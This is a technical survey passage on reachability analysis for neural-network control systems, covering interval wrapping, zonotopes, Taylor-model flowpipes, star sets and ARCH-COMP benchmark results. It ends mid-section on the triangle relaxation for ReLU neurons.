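# Reachability analysis algorithms for neural network control systems

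## The control loop and its reachable set

A neural network control system consists of a physical process, called the plant, and a trained neural network that controls it. The plant may be a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead, or a cart on a spring. The network receives the plant's state at regular intervals and outputs the acceleration, force or steering command to apply next. Engineers train the network by reinforcement learning or on the decisions of a conventional controller, but neither method guarantees anything about how the resulting system behaves. Reachability analysis can provide a guarantee by computing a region that contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. If that region contains no collisions, the system cannot collide from any of those starting states.

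The mathematics used in reachability analysis predates neural controllers. In the 1960s, Ramon Moore used interval arithmetic to put guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) reviews this history. The neural network adds a second nonlinear component, whose output repeatedly feeds back into the plant. Research groups compare their tools for analyzing the plant and network together at an annual friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems.

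### Plant, controller and specification

The plant obeys a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the vector of state variables (positions, speeds, angles), ẋ is its rate of change and u is the vector of control inputs. Time is divided into control periods of length τ. At the start of period k, the controller reads x(kτ) and computes u = κ(x(kτ)), where κ is the function the network implements. It holds this input constant until the next reading, a scheme called sample-and-hold. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan et al., 2021) requires f to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point, f changes at most in proportion to the change in its arguments. A starting state and a held input then determine exactly one trajectory.

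The model in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) also allows a conversion step before and after the network, and it treats the controller's computation as instantaneous. Some tools instead let the controller act continuously, which defines a different system and can change the verification result.

The controllers are feedforward networks, in which values pass through a chain of layers without looping back. Each neuron takes the outputs v₁, …, vₘ of the previous layer, forms a weighted sum, adds a constant called the bias and applies an activation function σ, so that its output is σ(c₁v₁ + … + cₘvₘ + b). A whole layer therefore maps a vector v to σ(Wv + b), with the weights in a matrix W and the biases in a vector b. Three activation functions cover nearly all the benchmarks:

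- ReLU, the larger of 0 and z, has a kink at zero and makes the whole network piecewise linear.
- The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1.
- The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Weighted sums cause little trouble, because several useful families of sets pass through them without error. The activation functions are where approximation enters.

A verification problem adds an initial set X₀ and either an unsafe set, which no trajectory may enter, or a goal set, which every trajectory must reach. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, the lead car starts between positions 90 and 110 at a speed close to 32, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 at a speed close to 30. The lead car brakes suddenly. The controller, with five layers of 20 neurons, issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds (50 control periods), the gap between the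 cars must stay at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. This minimum is about 52 at the follower's initial speed, and the starting gap is between 79 and 100. A unicycle benchmark has a goal set instead. The vehicle starts in a small box of states and must reach a small region around the origin within ten seconds.

### Why tools enclose the reachable set

The state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x₀ is written x(t, x₀). The reachable set at time t is Sₜ = {x(t, x₀) : x₀ ∈ X₀}, and the reachable set over K control periods is the union of all Sₜ for t from 0 to Kτ. If this union were known, a safety question could be answered by checking whether it overlaps the set of unsafe states.

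No algorithm can settle such questions for every loop. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved this for a plant whose next state is simply the control input. Their proof starts from the two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose program can increment a counter, decrement it, or jump to another line if it is zero. Whether such a machine ever halts is known to be undecidable. Its configuration consists of three whole numbers, the current line and the two counters, and Schilling and Zimmermann built a ReLU network with six hidden layers that computes the next configuration from any given one.

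The network must detect which line is current, which takes only a few ReLU neurons. If z is the current line number minus the number of the line being tested, then ReLU(z + 1) − 2·ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1) equals 1 at z = 0 and 0 at every other whole number. The control loop then runs the program one instruction per control period and reaches the target set exactly when the machine halts. A general method for deciding reachability would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The result holds even with a single starting state and whole-number weights.

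That proof needs an unlimited number of control periods, whereas practical tools fix a horizon. Even with a fixed horizon, the reachable set can be computed exactly only in special cases. If the plant is piecewise linear, runs in discrete time and has a ReLU controller, the exact reachable set is a finite union of polytopes (bounded shapes with flat sides), but Schilling and colleagues point out that the number of polytopes may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Deciding whether a single pass through a ReLU network can produce an output in a given polyhedron is already NP-complete. For plants with general nonlinear differential equations, even membership in Sₜ is undecidable. Smooth activations present a different obstacle. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that no finite combination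 of polynomial equations and inequalities describes the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, so set representations built from polynomials can enclose the graph but never equal it.

Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, or enclosure, which is a set that contains the reachable set and usually some other states. An enclosure is enough to prove safety, because if it does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set. It also proves that every trajectory has reached the goal if, at some time, the whole enclosure lies within the goal set.

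The reverse inferences do not hold. An enclosure may overlap the unsafe set because some trajectory enters it or only because the overapproximation extends into it. Xie and Alanwar note that an "unknown" result therefore gives no information about the system, since both safe and unsafe systems can produce it.

Each simulation run follows one starting state, so no finite number of runs can cover a set with infinitely many states. But a single bad run is good evidence of a fault. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call the search for such runs falsification and class it among the methods with weaker guarantees. Maler's tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) presents reachability analysis as breadth-first simulation, which advances all states by one step before going on to the next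 step. Ordinary simulation finishes one trajectory before starting another.

The tools combine simulation with reachability analysis. CORA, one of the four competition entrants, first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because numerical errors mean that simulation alone cannot prove the violation. A tool can therefore return one of three answers: verified, falsified (with a counterexample) or unknown.

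### The generic algorithm

Nearly every tool follows the same cycle. Set X̂₀ = X₀, the hat marking a computed enclosure, and for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1:

1. Enclose the control inputs. Compute a set Ûₖ that contains κ(x) for every x in X̂ₖ.
2. Enclose the plant's motion for one period. Compute a flowpipe, a chain of sets that covers every solution of ẋ = f(x, u) starting in X̂ₖ under a constant input from Ûₖ.
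3. Check the specification. If the flowpipe touches the unsafe set, stop and return "unknown", or retry with finer settings. If a goal set is at issue, test whether the enclosure lies inside it.
4. Take the part of the flowpipe at the end of the period as X̂ₖ₊₁ and repeat.

In step 2, the flowpipe has to cover the times between readings too, since a car can collide mid-period. Huang and colleagues split each period into shorter segments and enclose the motion over each. They also treat u as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero, so the held input becomes an ordinary part of the differential equation.

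The algorithm's correctness follows by induction. X̂₀ contains every true starting state. If X̂ₖ contains every state the system can be in after k periods, then X̂ₖ₊₁ contains every state it can be in after k + 1 periods, because steps 1 and 2 enclose everywhere the states in X̂ₖ can go next. This does not bound how much larger X̂ₖ is than the true reachable set. X̂ₖ may include states the system can never reach, and the algorithm must enclose their successors too.

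### Two ways for an enclosure to grow

The simplest enclosures are intervals, one for each variable, which together form a box. Interval arithmetic computes with them using these rules: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d], [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], and a product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. Every result is a valid bound, but it can be too wide because the rules treat each occurrence of a variable as independent, which is called the dependency problem. Neher and colleagues give the example x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. Its true range is [1/2, 2/3], but interval arithmetic divides [1, 2] by [2, 3] and returns [1/3, 1]. Rewriting the expression as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x occurs once, gives the exact range.

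In a control loop, it can ruin the analysis of a stable system. For example, suppose the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u has the controller u = −x, which two ReLU neurons implement exactly as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), and x starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. Substituting the controller into the plant gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), so the true reachable set halves every period.

With intervals, step 1 of the generic algorithm yields u ∈ [−1, 1]. This is the exact output range, so a better analysis of the network could not tighten it. Step 2 yields x + 0.5u ∈ [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]. Reaching 1.5 would require both x = 1 and u = 1, but the controller outputs u = −1 at x = 1. The interval for u does not preserve which input belongs to which state, and the next period starts from the inflated set.

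| Control periods | True set | Interval enclosure | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | 1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | 9 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.375 | 27 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 | 59,049 |

Suppose the unsafe set is everything beyond ±2. No trajectory ever leaves [−1, 1], yet the algorithm returns "unknown" in the second period.

The wrapping effect can occur without a controller. Neher and colleagues rotate the square [0, √2] × [0, √2], which has area 2, clockwise by 45 degrees about the origin. Its corners move to (0, 0), (1, −1), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the smallest upright box around them is [0, 2] × [−1, 1], which has area 4. Each interval is the exact range of its coordinate, but the box also contains four corner triangles outside the rotated square.

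Turning this box by another 45 degrees and boxing the result doubles the area again. After eight steps, the true square has made a full turn back to where it began, while the box has 256 times its area and sides 16 times as long. Shorter steps make the box grow even more over a full turn. Each turn by an angle θ of at most 90 degrees, followed by boxing, multiplies the side length by cos θ + sin θ. As the steps shrink, the side length's total growth factor over a full turn approaches e raised to the power 2π, about 535. Any plant that oscillates moves its states around in this way.

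In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier (2002) classifies wrapping as a special form of dependence caused by long chains of nested operations. In the rotated square, the two coordinates constrain each other, and the box drops that constraint. This is why researchers are interested in richer representations, such as zonotopes, which can be rotated without loss, and Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error interval.

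### Enclosing a range or enclosing a function

Step 1 largely determines how much of the dependency is preserved, and the methods for this step fall into two families. One bounds only the controller's output range, returning a set Ûₖ of possible inputs without recording which state produces which input. Huang and colleagues place NNV, a tool that combines a set-based analysis of the network with CORA's analysis of the plant, in this family. The approach can use any method for bounding a neural network's outputs, but it has the weakness shown in the table above. *ReachNN* (2019) raises the same objection to feeding output intervals into the plant analysis.

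The other family encloses the controller as a function. It computes a simple function p, usually a polynomial, and an error interval I such that κ(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in X̂ₖ. The control input remains an expression in the state, so the plant analysis can cancel terms before it evaluates anything. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, extend the idea to every element of the loop. They replace each element with a linear expression plus error terms so that the links between elements persist over many periods.

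In the example, suppose the analysis finds only that u ∈ −x + [−0.1, 0.1]. This bounds the outputs less tightly than the exact range does, because it allows inputs up to ±1.1. But substituting it into the dynamics gives x(k+1) ∈ 0.5x(k) + [−0.05, 0.05], so the enclosure shrinks to ±0.55, ±0.325 and ±0.2125, approaching ±0.1, which proves the loop safe even though the exact range could not.

Range methods work for some systems, and the same kind of arithmetic indicates when they will fail. For a plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu with u = −cx, the true set scales by |a − bc| in each period and the range-based enclosure scales by |a| + |bc|. With a = 0.5 and bc = 0.1, the factors are 0.4 and 0.6, so both sets shrink. If a is 1 or more, the plant would not settle without its controller, and the range-based enclosure grows in every period in which the controller acts, though this may be tolerable over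 a short horizon.

Function enclosures are also limited by the width of the error interval I, which carries no dependency information. Huang and colleagues warn that when I grows out of control, the method degrades into plain interval analysis. Dependency information can also be lost after step 1, when the result is passed to the plant analysis. Schilling and colleagues found that if the two analyses use different kinds of set, converting between them discards some of this information every control period.

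## Enclosing the plant's motion between control updates

The input is constant within a control period, so the plant follows a differential equation with no neural network in it. Several of the tools that the competition entrants use for the plant predate the work on neural controllers. CROWN-Reach calls the Flow* library, JuliaReach has the TMJets solver, and CORA began as a plant analyzer. All of them divide the control period into shorter steps of length h. For each step, they compute one set for the end of the step and another that covers the times in between. They differ in the sets they use and in how they bound the error that a nonlinear f introduces.

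### Zonotopes

A zonotope has a center c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ called generators:

Z = {c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ : −1 ≤ ζⱼ ≤ 1 for every j}.

The factors ζⱼ vary independently. One generator along each axis gives a box, while slanted or additional generators give other convex shapes, all symmetric about c. The zonotope's order is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions.

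Affine maps and Minkowski sums of zonotopes can be computed exactly. An affine map x ↦ Mx + b moves the center c to Mc + b and turns each generator gⱼ into Mgⱼ. The rotated square from the previous section is a zonotope with two generators, so rotating it causes no wrapping. The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B is the set of all a + b with a in A and b in B. To compute it, a tool adds the two centers and joins the two lists of generators.

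Each Minkowski sum makes the list of generators longer, so after many steps the tool has to shorten it, which is called order reduction. A common method keeps the longest generators and encloses the rest in a box. The box's half-width along each axis is the sum of the absolute values of the enclosed generators' entries for that axis. For example, the generators (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, −0.05) and (0, 0.05) become (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and the area they span grows from 0.10 to 0.16. This growth is the wrapping effect, confined to the smallest generators. The box also gets new factors that aren't linked to the old ones, so some dependency information is lost.

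### One step for a linear plant

When the plant is linear, ẋ = Ax + Bu, and the held input is again treated as a state variable, the combined vector z = (x, u) obeys ż = Āz. The matrix Ā has A and B in its upper rows and zeros below. After a step of length h, z equals e^(Āh) z(0). For a car with position s, speed v and held acceleration u, this gives a new position of s + hv + h²u/2 and a new speed of v + hu. Because the step is a linear map, the tool multiplies the center and every generator by e^(Āh) and obtains the end-of-step set without any enlargement.

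Trajectories curve between the start and end of a time step, so the tool encloses the start set, the end set and the straight lines connecting them, then enlarges the result to cover the curvature. Over a step of length h, a trajectory differs from the straight line between its endpoints by at most h²/8 times the largest magnitude of its second derivative. For ẋ = −x with x starting between 0.9 and 1.1 and h = 0.1, this bound is less than 0.0014.

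A constant input is easier to handle than a disturbance that can change at any moment, such as wind, which adds a Minkowski sum to every step. In the competition's report on linear plants, Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) give times for a vibrating beam with 2,000 state variables and an uncertain load. JuliaReach, which used a different set representation for this problem, took 3.7 seconds when the load was constant, but 869 seconds and steps 900 times shorter when the load could vary. CORA's time rose only from 37 to 68 seconds.

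### Linearizing a nonlinear plant

CORA's basic method for nonlinear plants, conservative linearization, replaces f with a linear function plus a bounded error. Around an expansion point z*, each component satisfies

fᵢ(z) = fᵢ(z*) + ∇fᵢ(z*)·(z − z*) + ½(z − z*)ᵀHᵢ(ξ)(z − z*),

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives and ξ is some point between z* and z. The last term is the Lagrange remainder. Its exact value is unknown because ξ is unknown, but interval arithmetic can bound the second derivatives over a whole region. As *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) explains, the method then treats the error as an additional uncertain input to a linear system. The enclosure is the Minkowski sum of the linear system's reachable set and the set of deviations that the error can cause.

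The competition's TORA benchmark models a cart on a spring, stabilized by an arm inside it, and contains the equation ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃. The angle x₃ starts between −0.4 and −0.3. Linearizing at −0.35 leaves a remainder of at most 0.05 × sin 0.4 × 0.05², or about 0.00005. If the enclosure of x₃ later becomes ten times as wide around the same point, the bound rises to about 0.009, nearly 200 times as much. A wide enclosure therefore produces a large remainder, which widens the next enclosure. The remainder also depends on the point of linearization, and *Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2022) cites a proof that the center of the reachable set minimizes its norm.

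*Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) states that the error bound holds only while trajectories stay inside the region used to compute it. But how far they travel depends on the error. To resolve this circularity, the tool assumes an error set, computes the step with it, and bounds the error over the resulting region. If this bound fits inside the assumed set, the step is valid. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the assumed set and tries again.

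Polynomialization keeps more terms of the Taylor expansion. Keeping the quadratic term limits the error in the TORA equation to at most 0.000002 at the initial width, and the error grows with the cube of the width instead of the square. But a quadratic function maps a zonotope to a shape that is no longer a zonotope. CORA can represent such shapes with polynomial zonotopes, in which factors may multiply each other.

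CORA's settings in the competition show how much the difficulty varies. Linearization was enough for a driving scenario with ten state variables, described in the competition's report on nonlinear plants (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026). CORA took 20 steps of 0.005 seconds for each held input, limited the zonotopes to order 20 (200 generators), and finished in 152 seconds. A pair of coupled oscillators required far more intervention, according to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2024). The CORA team used polynomialization with order 100, split the initial set into 13 parts, and inserted two artificial boundaries by hand to keep the enclosure from exploding. The run took 870 seconds, while JuliaReach solved the problem in 1.2 seconds with Taylor models.

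### Taylor models

A Taylor model over a domain D is a pair (p, I) of a polynomial p and a remainder interval I. It encloses a function g if g(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D. It is thus a function enclosure in the sense of the previous section, whereas a zonotope encloses only a range. In *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, the work behind Flow*, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2012) point out that a zonotope is a Taylor model of order 1, and that lowering any Taylor model to order 1 yields a zonotope.

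Sums are simple: (p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂). For products, the tool multiplies the polynomials and removes the terms whose degree exceeds the chosen order k. If r denotes the removed terms and B(·) an interval containing a polynomial's range over D, the result is

- polynomial: p₁p₂ − r
- remainder: I₁·B(p₂) + B(p₁)·I₂ + I₁·I₂ + B(r).

On [−1, 1], the product of 1 + x and 1 − x, each with remainder ±0.01, is 1 − x² with remainder ±0.0401 at order 2. At order 1, the term −x² has to move into the remainder, which becomes [−1.0401, 0.0401], leaving the constant polynomial 1. The enclosure is still valid but no longer depends on x. Tools may also discard terms below the order limit. Ariadne, another Taylor-model tool, moves terms with small coefficients into its error bound to keep the polynomials short, as *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023) describes.

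### Building a flowpipe and checking its remainder

To enclose the motion over one step, Flow* looks for a polynomial in the starting state and time, together with a valid remainder. Both come from the Picard operator, which takes a candidate trajectory g and returns

P(g)(x₀, t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(x₀, s)) ds.

The true solution is the only function that P leaves unchanged. Starting from the constant x₀, the tool applies P repeatedly, dropping terms above the chosen order, until the polynomial p stops changing. Chen and colleagues show that an order-n polynomial needs at most n rounds.

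At this stage p is only an approximation. The tool picks a trial remainder I, applies P to p + I and writes the result as p + J. If J lies inside I, then p + I is a valid enclosure by Schauder's fixed-point theorem. For each starting state, p + I describes a tube of continuous functions. If P maps every function in the tube to a function in the tube, then the tube contains a fixed point of P, which is the true trajectory.

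The plant ẋ = −x with x(0) = 1 + 0.1a, where a ranges over [−1, 1], can be worked by hand for h = 0.1 and order 2 in time. Write c for 1 + 0.1a, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The Picard iterates are c, then c(1 − t), then c(1 − t + t²/2). The next round adds only −ct³/6, which exceeds the order, so

p = (1 + 0.1a)(1 − t + t²/2).

Applying P to p plus an unknown error e(t) gives p − ct³/6 − ∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds. The cubic term lies between −1.1 × 0.001/6 ≈ −1.83 × 10⁻⁴ and 0. If |e| is at most r, the integral lies within ±0.1r. The following table shows the results for three guesses, in units of 10⁻⁴.

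| Guess I | Result J | J inside I? |
|---|---|---|
| [−1.0, 1.0] | [−1.93, 0.10] | No |
| [−2.0, 2.0] | [−2.03, 0.20] | No |
| [−2.1, 2.1] | [−2.04, 0.21] | Yes |

The smallest symmetric guess that passes is ±2.04 × 10⁻⁴, while the largest true error of p is 1.79 × 10⁻⁴. Once a guess passes, J is also a valid remainder, and the tool can use it in place of I or apply P again to tighten it. At t = 0.1, the expression 0.905 + 0.0905a + [−0.000204, 0.000021] encloses the state. It spans roughly 0.8143 to 0.9955, while the true range is 0.8144 to 0.9953. Because the expression still contains a, the next step can start from it and retain the dependence on each trajectory's starting point.

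With a nonlinear plant, enlarging the guessed error interval can fail to help because it also enlarges the result. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) works through one step of ẋ = x² for starting states z between 1 and 1.25, using the polynomial p = z + z²t, step size h = 1/8 and guess I = [−1/8, 1/8]. Squaring p + e, where e is the error, produces the terms 2pe and e², so the result grows with the guess. Here the result is J = [−3/64, 21/256], which lies inside I, so the guess passes. With the same polynomial and a step of 1/3, no interval would pass, although the solutions exist until at least t = 0.8.

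According to Geretti and colleagues (2026), TMJets first computes a Taylor polynomial without any guarantee and derives the step length from its last two time coefficients. It then integrates again with interval coefficients to get a candidate remainder, which must pass the Picard check. If the remainder fails, TMJets enlarges it or shortens the step.

Over many steps the remainders bring back the wrapping effect, since each one is a box. Flow* and Ariadne counter this by preconditioning. They store each piece of the flowpipe as two Taylor models, one that maps the initial states to coordinates fitted to the current set and another that describes the motion in those coordinates. This keeps the enclosures tight, but using them takes more computation. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) notes that Flow* has to combine each pair symbolically before it can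 evaluate the flowpipe accurately, for instance to check whether the flowpipe touches an unsafe set.

The method is sound in theory, but implementations can contain errors. Qian and Platzer wrote a proof checker for such flowpipes and ran it on 17 of them, computed for plants without neural controllers. It accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. Eight of the nine rejections occurred because the first step failed the Picard check. A rejected flowpipe might still contain every trajectory, so they also looked for actual errors and found one in each of these two tools, both for ẋ = x². A true solution exceeded Flow*'s upper bound by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and Flow* reported "safe" for a limit that this solution violates. In JuliaReach's solver, the excess was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Errors of this size would rarely matter against a safety margin of several meters,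 but they mean that a "verified" answer from these versions is not strictly a proof. CORA's answers are also not strictly proofs, because its developers chose to ignore rounding errors, which they consider usually negligible.

### What the user sets, and what it costs

| Setting | Benefit of a finer setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | Smaller error per step | More steps |
| Polynomial order in time | Smaller remainder for the same step | More terms to compute and integrate |
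| Polynomial order in the state | Retains curved dependence on the starting state | Number of terms rises steeply with dimension |
| Number of generators | Less frequent or milder order reduction | More memory and time in every step |

In the example ẋ = −x, the smallest valid symmetric remainder is 6.1 × 10⁻³ at order 1, 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ at order 2 and 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ at order 3. Halving the step at order 2 reduces it to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per step, but the tool then needs two steps. Raising the order therefore seems better than halving the step in one dimension. In higher dimensions, raising the order can add many more terms, because a polynomial of degree k in m variables can have (m + k)!/(m! k!) of them. The cruise-control plant has eight variables (six states, one held input and time), so each component can have up to 495 terms at order 4 and 12,870 at order 8. TMJets therefore sets the order in time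 and the order in the state separately. In the driving scenario, JuliaReach used order 5 in time but only order 1 in the state, and finished in 32 seconds.

Raising the order of a Taylor expansion can also widen the enclosure. A Taylor series converges only within a certain distance of its expansion point, which depends on where the function becomes infinite in the complex plane. Xie and Alanwar give the example 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], whose series around 0 converges only for |x| < 0.2. At degree 10, their Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, and further terms widened it exponentially. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which approximates the function over the whole interval instead of around one point, gave an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Splitting the set also helps, since each part is narrower. The choice between Taylor and Chebyshev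 polynomials makes no difference for polynomial plants, because their dynamics need no approximation.

Users can leave some of these choices to the tools. Flow* (Chen et al., 2013) offers adaptive step sizes and orders, TMJets adjusts its step to an error tolerance, and CORA has a mode that tunes all its parameters during the run. Users still do some tuning by hand. On a chemical reaction benchmark whose variables change at very different speeds, the JuliaReach team lowered the tolerance from 10⁻¹⁰ in 2024 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ in 2026 and switched to a newer variant of the solver. The number of steps rose from 3,494 to 33,430, and the width of the final enclosure fell from 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

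### Plants in discrete time

If the plant is a difference equation x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), much of this machinery is unnecessary. There is no motion between readings to enclose and no unknown solution to find, so the tool only has to evaluate f on the current set. For a linear f, the zonotope step is exact. For a polynomial f, Taylor-model arithmetic introduces no error beyond the terms it truncates. For other functions, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) describes the usual approach, which linearizes f, bounds the Lagrange remainder by an interval and adds it as a zonotope. This avoids the circularity of the continuous case, because the remainder bound has to hold only on the current set, which has already been computed.

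Analysis can be much faster in discrete time. For the beam with a varying load, JuliaReach took 6.5 seconds in discrete time and 869 in continuous time. But the discrete plant is often an approximation. The competition's discrete-time versions use forward Euler integration, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))Δt. For ẋ = −x and Δt = 0.1, this multiplies the state by 0.9 per step, whereas the continuous plant multiplies it by 0.9048. The difference reaches 0.005 for the starting states above, about 26 times the remainder in the Taylor model. A proof for the discrete plant therefore does not hold for the continuous one unless it is extended to bound this difference and cover the times between steps. Xie and Alanwar certify a discrete map built with a more accurate integration rule. They describe both extensions but do not include them.

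### Interval and mixed-monotone methods

The methods that require the least computation enclose the state in a box and track only its sides. Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lower and upper bounds on xᵢ. A trajectory can leave through the lower side only where xᵢ = lᵢ, so it suffices for the derivative of lᵢ to be at most the minimum of fᵢ on that side. Likewise, it suffices for the derivative of uᵢ to be at least the maximum of fᵢ on the upper side. For a plant with n states, these rules give 2n differential equations, called the embedding system. A single trajectory of this system encloses every trajectory of the plant that starts in the initial box.

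The smallest and largest values are easy to find if the plant is mixed monotone in the simplest sense, meaning that each fᵢ always increases or always decreases with each of the other variables, because the extremes then lie at known corners of the box. Otherwise, interval arithmetic can bound them. For ẋ = −x, the embedding system is l̇ = −l, u̇ = −u, and its solution gives the exact reachable set. The tool immrax builds on this approach, which takes about as much computation as one ordinary simulation with twice as many variables. A strict proof also has to account for the numerical error of that simulation.

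This method's weakness is wrapping. For a plant that rotates its state, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, the embedding system is l̇₁ = l₂, u̇₁ = u₂, l̇₂ = −u₁ and u̇₂ = −l₁. Subtracting the lower-bound equations from the upper-bound ones shows that each width grows at a rate equal to the other width. Each side of a square box therefore grows by a factor of e^(2π) in one full turn, which is the limit that repeated boxing approached in the previous section.

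## Zonotopes and star sets through ReLU controllers

Step 1 of the generic algorithm propagates a set of states through the controller's layers. Zonotopes can be propagated exactly through each layer's affine map v ↦ Wv + b, just as they can through a linear plant's step. The error comes only from some of the ReLUs that follow.

Let l and u be the smallest and largest values of a neuron's input z over the current set. In this section, u is a bound and κ(x) is the control input. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves z unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and the tool sets that coordinate to zero in the center and in every generator, which is also an affine map. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided. Its output is 0 for some states in the set and z for others, so no single affine map describes ReLU over the whole set.

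### The zonotope band

A zonotope tool encloses the bent graph of ReLU in a band with parallel sides. Suppose the sides have slope λ, between 0 and 1. The difference ReLU(z) − λz is 0 at z = 0 and rises toward both ends, to −λl at z = l and (1 − λ)u at z = u. The band must be at least as high as the larger of these two values. A steeper slope raises the value at l and lowers the one at u, so the band is lowest where they are equal:

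−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l) and a height of h = −ul/(u − l).

The zonotope enclosure of a ReLU neuron with input z is y = λz + h/2 ± h/2, where λ is the slope and h is the vertical height. For inputs in [−1, 2], λ and h are both 2/3, so y = 2z/3 + 1/3 ± 1/3. This parallelogram is 3 wide and has an area of 2. It contains outputs down to −2/3, although ReLU never returns a negative number.

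To apply the rule, the tool scales the existing generators and adds a new one. If z = 0.5 + 1.5ζ₁, the output is y = 2/3 + ζ₁ + ζ₂/3, where ζ₂ is a new factor for the band's height. Because ζ₁ still appears in y, the output remains linked to the input.

This link matters in the example from the first section, where the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5κ(x(k)) has the controller κ(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) = −x and x starts in [−1, 1]. Both neurons are undecided, and each band has slope magnitude 1/2 and height 1/2. Subtracting them gives κ(x) ∈ −x ± 0.5. This allows control inputs up to ±1.5, while the interval result allows only ±1. But the −x term cancels half of the state in the plant equation, so the next state lies within ±0.75, compared with ±1.5 for intervals. Each further step shrinks the enclosure by another quarter.

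The tool can compute the bounds l and u directly from a zonotope by summing the absolute values of the generators' entries, which makes the method very fast. Sasaki and colleagues note that JuliaReach uses zonotopes for its controllers.

### Star sets and exact splitting

Star sets keep the center and the list of vectors but allow any linear inequalities on the coefficients, in place of the fixed limits −1 and 1. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define a star as

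Θ = {c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d},

where v₁, …, vₘ are the basis vectors, α is the vector of coefficients, and the matrix C and vector d hold the inequalities. A zonotope is a star whose only inequalities are −1 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1. Stars can represent every bounded polyhedron.

Two operations on stars are exact and take little computation. An affine map changes only c and the basis vectors. Intersecting a star with a half-space hᵀx ≤ g only adds the inequality (hᵀV)α ≤ g − hᵀc, where V is the matrix of basis vectors. An earlier method by the same group stored ordinary polyhedra, for which affine maps take a lot of computation and the tool has to convert repeatedly between descriptions by faces and by corners.

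The exact algorithm processes a layer as follows:

1. Map the star through the layer's weights and biases.
2. Find the range of each neuron's input.
3. At each undecided neuron, cut the star into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z < 0. Keep the first part as it is and set the neuron's coordinate to 0 in the second.
4. Pass every resulting star to the next layer.

The neuron's input z in [−1, 2] can be written as z = 0.5 + 1.5α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. It is non-negative exactly when α ≥ −1/3. One star therefore has y = 0.5 + 1.5α for α between −1/3 and 1, and the other has y = 0 for α between −1 and −1/3. Together they form the exact graph of ReLU on [−1, 2].

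Each undecided neuron can double the number of stars, so a network with N undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ stars. The actual number is usually far smaller, because one cut often decides other neurons too. In the two-neuron controller above, cutting at x = 0 fixes the sign of both neurons' inputs and leaves two stars instead of four. The stars are independent, so a tool can process them in parallel.

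Every output star has the same coefficients as the input set, so the algorithm can also trace unsafe outputs back to the inputs that cause them. If an output star overlaps the unsafe set, the algorithm adds the unsafe set's inequalities to the star's own and applies them all to the input star's center and basis vectors. This gives exactly the inputs that violate the specification in the part of the input set that maps to that star. Repeating this for every output star gives the complete set of counterexamples. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) applies the same splitting to other piecewise linear activation functions.

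### The triangle

To avoid splitting, the approximate algorithm adds one new coefficient β for the output of each undecided neuron, with three inequalities:
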